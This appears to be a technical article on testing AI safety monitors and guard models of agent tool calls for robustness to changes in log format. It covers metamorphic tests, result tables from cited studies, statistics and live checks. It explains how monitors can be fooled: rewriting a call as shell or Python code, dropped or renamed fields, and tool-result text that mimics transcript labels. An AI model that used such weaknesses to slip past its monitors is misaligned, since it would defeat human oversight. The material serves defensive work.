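Escaping gives less protection when the monitor is a prompted language model. Its adapter often turns records back into a readable transcript, with labels such as "User" and "Tool result" above each piece of text. If the adapter removes the escaping, text inside a tool result can look like a new label. Keeping each value as an escaped JSON string makes the boundaries clearer, but the model still reads labels and values as one stream of text, and no parser enforces the boundaries between them.

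## How to test a monitor against changes of structure

A team can test how its monitor would handle a new log format before the format changes. It takes traces with known labels, writes each one in several equivalent forms, runs every form through the whole monitoring system, and compares the verdicts trace by trace. This is a metamorphic test, like the ones Zhang and colleagues ran on uploaded documents. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) applies the idea to guard models that check agents' tool calls, and is the closest published experiment to the one a team would run on its own logs.

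### A published test on tool calls

Many coding agents do most of their work through one or two general tools that run code or shell commands. The action that a guard model has to judge is then a string inside another call. In this style, the email call could take any of these forms:

```
send_email      {"to": "lee@outside.example", "attachment": "customers.csv"}
execute_python  {"code": "send_email(to='lee@outside.example', attachment='customers.csv')"}
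execute_bash    {"command": "send_email --to lee@outside.example --attachment customers.csv"}
```

Demirkiran and Ernstberger took single agent steps from TS-Bench and rewrote only the proposed action, leaving the user's request, the history and the label unchanged. They used ordinary code to write the Python and shell forms, parse each one back, and check that the tool and arguments matched the original exactly. All 6,764 steps with readable JSON arguments passed, and they left out the other 418.

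They also ran two placebos, which are changes that should have no effect at all. One added a space after the action. The other added a definition of the Python tool to the list of available tools, without using it. The table shows what the shell form did on the 1,220 AgentDojo steps, in percentage points except for the second column:

| Guard model | False positive rate, original form | Change in false positive rate | Change in recall | Flips above placebo |
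|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 | 43.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 | 22.5 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 | 15.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 | +1.7 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +1.2 | +0.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
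| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The general models at the bottom hardly changed. Four of the five specialised guard models raised far more false alarms, and TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of the 868 harmless steps. Users would notice this quickly.

Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole traces or plans, and they did poorly on these steps even in the original form. TS-Guard and StepGuard are a fairer comparison because both judge single steps and were trained on JSON calls. Results changed a lot for only one of them, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they can't tell which property caused the difference.

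Adding the unused tool definition as a placebo was enough to raise Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points. Without that placebo, the researchers might have attributed this gain to the Python form.

The study didn't use stored logs, reorder JSON keys or change a schema version, and it tried only one style of each form. A team would have to add those tests itself.

### Choosing traces and transformations

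The team should build the test set from raw log records, not from text the adapter has prepared. Harmful traces are rare in ordinary use, so most will probably come from past incidents and staged attacks. The set should include both obvious and borderline cases, since a small change in a monitor's score is more likely to flip a verdict near the threshold.

Each trace needs a label only once. If a new form really is equivalent, it inherits the label. The next table runs from mild changes to severe ones:

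| Change | Does it keep the meaning? | How code can check |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces and line breaks between JSON items | Yes | Parse both forms and compare |
| Order of keys in an object | Yes, unless a key repeats | The same, after rejecting repeated keys |
| Arguments as a quoted string | Yes | Parse the inner string too, then compare |
| Renamed fields | Yes, if the new names are as clear as the old | Apply the list of renames in reverse |
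| Deeper nesting | Yes, if every old field has exactly one new place | Move the fields back |
| One record split into several | Yes, if identifiers and order survive | Join the records again |
| New schema version | Only in part | Convert back what has a counterpart, and list the rest |
| A tool call written as code or a shell command | For simple calls | Parse the command back into a call |
| Traces from an unfamiliar agent framework | Often not | Code can't settle this, so people have to compare samples |

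Renaming a field can take information away from a language model, even though a program with the right mapping could restore the original from any new name. If "to" becomes "f3", the model loses a clue about what the address is for, so a flipped verdict isn't purely a reaction to layout.

An unfamiliar framework may record different facts, such as memory lookups that the old one never logged. A team can convert its existing traces to the new framework's format, which keeps the content fixed. Running an agent in the new framework also changes what the agent does, so traces from those runs need their own labels.

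Reordering events, cutting off long values and removing the agent's stated reasoning all take away evidence, so these changes don't belong in the equivalent set. They are still worth testing because real adapters make them, but a changed verdict may be reasonable. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the reasoning from AgentDojo steps, Claude Sonnet 5's false positive rate fell by 3.2 percentage points and AgentDoG's rose by 11.9.

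Here is code for the nested version of the email record, with its reverse:

```python
def nest(call):
    args = dict(call["arguments"])
    to = args.pop("to")
    return {"schema_version": 2, "name": call["name"],
            "arguments": {"message": {"recipients": [{"address": to}], **args}}}

def unnest(call):
    msg = dict(call["arguments"]["message"])
    to = msg.pop("recipients")[0]["address"]
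    return {"name": call["name"], "arguments": {"to": to, **msg}}

assert unnest(nest(call)) == call
```

The last line is meant to stop the test if the round trip loses or changes anything. But Python treats 1 and True as equal, so the line would miss a change from one to the other. Comparing the two records as canonical JSON catches that change.

A call rewritten as a plain English sentence is much harder to verify. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had one language model write the sentences and other models try to recover the original calls from them. Another model then reviewed the 185 sentences that had failed a check. The four guard models that need a parsed tool call rejected every sentence as input, without judging it.

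### Running the whole system

Testers should insert the altered records where real records enter, in the log store or the stream that feeds the adapter. Testing only the language model, with a prepared prompt, would miss every fault in the adapter.

An adapter can change a trace before the monitor receives it. *RePolicy* (2026), for example, compares guard models on 7,369 recorded traces, using an adapter that skips empty fields and cuts the middle out of overlong traces. If a guard model requires a user request and the trace has none, the adapter inserts "No user request was recorded". This is sensible for a fixed research dataset. In production, a similar adapter could miss a request that had moved to a new field and give the monitor a trace that wrongly states there was no request.

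The team should save the adapter's output for every form, because comparing these outputs often reveals the fault without any calls to a model. If the output for the nested email lacks the recipient, the adapter needs fixing. If the output is identical for both forms, any flip is random variation. A flip suggests that the model itself is sensitive to format only when the same content reaches it in a different layout.

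A test of a structural change has to keep everything else fixed, including the monitor's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same chat responses using twelve differently worded prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. So a developer who updates the adapter and rewords the prompt in the same release can't tell which one changed the verdicts.

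The test should also record "no verdict" as a separate result. In Zhang's study, 4.6% of the judgments were unreadable. A team that drops these judgments could miss the main effect of a new format, so it should report the flip rate both without them and with each one counted as a flip.

### Measuring repeat-run noise

A language model can give different verdicts on the same input, even with its randomness setting at zero. If a monitor's verdict changes after a format change, the format may therefore not be the cause. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. Weng, Feng and Xie tested language models that read an agent trace and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. They changed the wording of the policy, not the traces, so their results don't measure sensitivity to log format, but their method applies directly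 to format changes.

They rewrote the policy in ways that kept its meaning, and three people checked the rewrites for equivalence. One kind of rewrite changed the sentence structure, another replaced words with synonyms, and a third moved the exceptions to the front. Each judge also assessed every trace three times under the original policy. The excess flip rate is

excess = P(flip after a rewrite) − P(flip between identical runs)

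| Judge | Noise between identical runs | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were noise, and Claude Haiku was the model that reacted to the rewrites. Raw flip rates, which include the noise, are about 7.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 4.3% for Claude Haiku, so they make GPT-5.4-mini look nearly twice as sensitive to wording.

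Equivalent rewrites changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge, no more often than running the same prompt again did. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile" because 31% of its verdict flips came from equivalent rewrites of clear-cut traces, but they don't subtract noise from that figure. Half the traces in their main sample for this measure were clear-cut, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so about 30% of flips would fall in this category if they occurred at random. The rating seems too harsh, although the judge's different verdicts on 6.3% of identical pairs are a separate problem.

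Gemini 3 Flash's excess rate of 7.6% leaves out 153 "no verdict" comparisons, in which its answer to the rewritten policy was unreadable. Counting those as flips raises the rate to 26.6%.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the judges' verdicts depended on the policy by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. A log test needs a similar check, since a monitor that approves everything will never change its verdict. The team can change lee@outside.example to a colleague's address and confirm that the alert goes away.

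The number of traces needed depends on the noise. Let p₀ be the noise rate and δ the smallest excess that the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, Weng and colleagues give

n ≥ (1.96 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁)² / δ²

where σ₀² = p₀(1 − p₀) and σ₁² = (p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ). With 5% noise, detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 185 traces, and 3 points takes 477. Three runs per trace were enough to estimate the noise in their study, and doubling that to six changed the estimates by at most 0.4 points.

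### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 200 harmful traces and runs each one through its monitor in the original form and in the nested form:

| | Caught when nested | Missed when nested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in the original form | 146 | 34 | 180 |
| Missed in the original form | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Recall falls from 90% (180/200) on the original form to 75% (150/200) on the changed form. The monitor misses 34 traces it had caught and catches 4 it had missed, so its verdict flips on 19% of the traces (38/200). Running it twice on the original form gives different verdicts on 3% of the traces, so the flip rate is 16 points above that baseline.

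McNemar's test checks whether the fall in recall could be chance. It ignores the 162 traces whose verdict stayed the same and asks whether the flips are lopsided. If b traces are caught only in the original form and c only in the nested form, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 4)² / (34 + 4) = 900 / 38 ≈ 23.7

The test statistic is 23.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value that high only about once in a million tests. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of recall is about 9 to 21 percentage points.

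The test doesn't replace the flip rate, because 19 flips in each direction would give a statistic of zero.

A team that tests ten formats should also expect an occasional false positive. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest of ten must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. The test stops at the first p-value that fails.

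The team then runs the monitor on 2,000 harmless traces with its alert threshold unchanged. Alerts rise from 20 to 90, so the false positive rate goes from 1% to 4.5%. The monitor has become worse at telling harmful traces from harmless ones, and moving the threshold can't fix that. A lower threshold would add even more false alarms, and a higher one would miss even more harm.

The effect on reviewers depends on how rare harm is. Suppose one trace in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 traces, the monitor used to raise about 1,089 alerts, of which 90 were correct. With nested records, it raises about 4,570, of which 75 are correct. Reviewers have about four times as many alerts to check and find fewer harmful traces.

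A clean result also has limits. If a team tests 300 independent pairs and finds no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as the p that solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1%. The team can be 95% confident that the rate is below that, for traces like the ones it tested and for that one transformation. An agent with a million tool calls a day could still have up to 10,000 flips. The pairs also have to be independent. Three hundred steps cut from 30 traces share most of their content, and count for much less than 300 separate traces. Demirkiran and Ernstberger allowed for this by resampling whole traces when they calculated their margins of error.

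### Checks while the monitor is running

No test set covers every future format, so the team also needs checks on live records. A schema validator compares each record with the expected names, types and nesting before the adapter reads it. Teams that use OpenTelemetry can do this with Weaver, a free tool described in the project's *Observability by Design*. Its "live-check" command compares the records an application emits with the official conventions or a team's own. Another command, "registry diff", compares two versions of the conventions and highlights breaking changes, so a team can run it before upgrading a library.

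The validator should raise an alarm for unknown versions as well as unknown fields. These alarms will often come from harmless changes, so a team may want to group them so that a new field produces one message instead of one for every log entry that contains it.

Counting records is the simplest check and perhaps the most useful. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes an agent that skips malformed lines when it loads its own log and writes a warning for each. Skipping them keeps one damaged record from making the whole log unusable, but if nobody reads the warnings, the failure is almost silent. A monitor should instead publish the number of records received, parsed, judged and skipped, separately for each agent and format version.

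The agent program should keep its own count of the tool calls it runs. If it ran 100,000 calls and the monitor judged 92,000, something lost 8% of them, even if the logs show no error.

Valid records can still be wrong, as Cloudflare's feature file was, so the team should track a few values that ought to stay steady. One is the share of send_email calls with no recipient, which should be almost zero. After the change to nested records, an adapter that still looked for "to" would raise that share to 100%.

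Planted test events check the whole chain from logging to alert. For example, a test agent could send a fake customers.csv to an outside address that the firm controls every hour, and the team would expect an alert within a few minutes. The events should come from every framework and format version in use, or they could miss a partial migration. The team should keep the list of planted events outside the log, because a monitor might learn to recognise a label such as "test". The events should also be easy to catch, so that a miss suggests a fault. If the monitor normally catches a planted event 99% of the time, two independent misses in a row would happen by chance only once in 10,000 pairs, which is rare enough to justify paging someone.

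Finally, the team should run its format tests before any change to logging, as well as before changes to the monitor. This takes coordination. OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Schemas* describes the conventions, the programs that emit records and the programs that consume them as coupled, so it is hard to change one without the others. Even specialists run into this problem. The talk *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions and How to Avoid Broken Observability*, by Gurumurthy and Querel (2025), engineers at Datadog and F5, describes how changes to the conventions for web requests and deployments disrupted Datadog's customers.

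For the most realistic test, the team can replay saved model replies and tool results through the agent program, once with the old logging library and once with the new one. The agent does the same things both times, so the two logs form a natural pair.

### One standard format or training on many

If the tests find a problem, the team can convert all logs to one standard format before the monitor reads them, or train the monitor on many formats.

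The evidence for conversion is stronger. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that turns their Python and shell forms back into the original call. With the parser in front of the guard model, the shifts of 21 to 47 points in the false positive rate disappear. This must happen, because the guard model receives its original input again, but it shows how little code the repair can take. Zhang and colleagues' results with format routing also favour conversion.

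A standard format can cover very different kinds of action. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that converts typing into a calendar app, a direct call to the calendar's interface and a language model's tool call into the same type of event. Each event includes the session, agent, channel, type of action, target, payload, time, origin and context. One rule about calendar entries can then cover all three kinds of action.

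The main drawback of converting logs is maintenance. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most conversion methods need a separate mapping or parser for each source, which someone has to extend when a new format appears. One system in the review, FOAP, uses a language model to help convert unfamiliar records. It tolerates changes better, but in tests of its prototype, conversion failed more often when events were more varied and slowed down when they were complex. It also puts a second language model in front of the monitor, which adds noise and may itself be sensitive to format.

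Wang and colleagues also warn that records with the same structure can mean different things. Suppose one framework writes "success" when a tool runs without an error, and another writes it only when the tool has done what the agent wanted. After conversion, both records have the same value in a "status" field, and a monitor can no longer distinguish them. A faulty converter also affects every agent at once. The team should therefore keep the raw records and link each converted record to its source, as *OpenClawBench* (2026) does so that people can check a verdict against the original session.

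Training on varied formats has produced large gains in at least one model, UniGuard. But Pham and colleagues don't claim that it can handle entirely new tools or types of harm, and they note that their synthetic traces may be simpler than real ones. A team that rents a closed model can't train it, and training can't restore a recipient that the adapter has dropped. Training on varied formats may also be unnecessary. StepGuard was trained on JSON calls, and its performance held steady when the calls became shell commands, perhaps because its training data paired the same history with different next actions.

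Varied training is most useful where conversion can't work. A parser can turn a one-line shell command back into a tool call, but it can't convert a script that reads addresses from a file and emails each of them, because the recipients aren't in the script. A monitor has to judge that script unconverted, and it will do better if it was trained on many ways of writing the same action.

Most teams should start with conversion because it is cheaper, ordinary software tests can check it, and it works with any monitor. Training on varied formats is a good second step for records the converter can't handle. The team still has to count those records, because a converter that passes them on unchanged or drops them without reporting it recreates the original problem.
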